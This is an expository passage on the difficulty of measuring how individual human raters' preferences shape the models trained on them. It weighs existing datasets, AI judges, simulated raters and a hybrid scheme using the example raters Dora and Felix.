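A researcher could start with existing datasets that record who made each judgment, such as MultiPref, which Cao and colleagues have used to estimate how reliable each rater is. But each person judged relatively few pairs, and mostly different ones from everyone else. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a newer dataset on privacy, an average of 2.47 people judged each training prompt. If Dora judged questions about debt and Felix judged questions about travel, a difference between the models trained on their judgments could come from the questions rather than the raters. The researcher also can't easily ask the same people to repeat their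 judgments, so momentary slips would be hard to separate from lasting preferences.

AI judges can provide as many judgments as the experiment needs. A researcher could use several of them to do a trial run of the whole experiment, measure how much results vary between random seeds, and find out how many judgments it takes to change a model. But the differences between AI judges reflect the models and instructions the researcher picked, so they can't show how much real people vary.

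Simulated raters are meant to fill that gap by imitating particular people, but in PRISM-X they were poor at predicting an individual's favourite model. More information doesn't necessarily fix this. Chen and colleagues gave language models 50 examples of an annotator's work, a written profile of the annotator, or both, and found the imitations limited and unstable. Training a model on the person's own answers worked better.

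As a compromise, Dora could judge 300 pairs herself, and a model trained on those choices could judge the remaining 1,700. This would save about 28 hours of her time, but the model would have to predict her judgments on anything the 300 pairs didn't cover. If it predicted that she would respond as most people do, her models and Felix's would be more alike than they should be.
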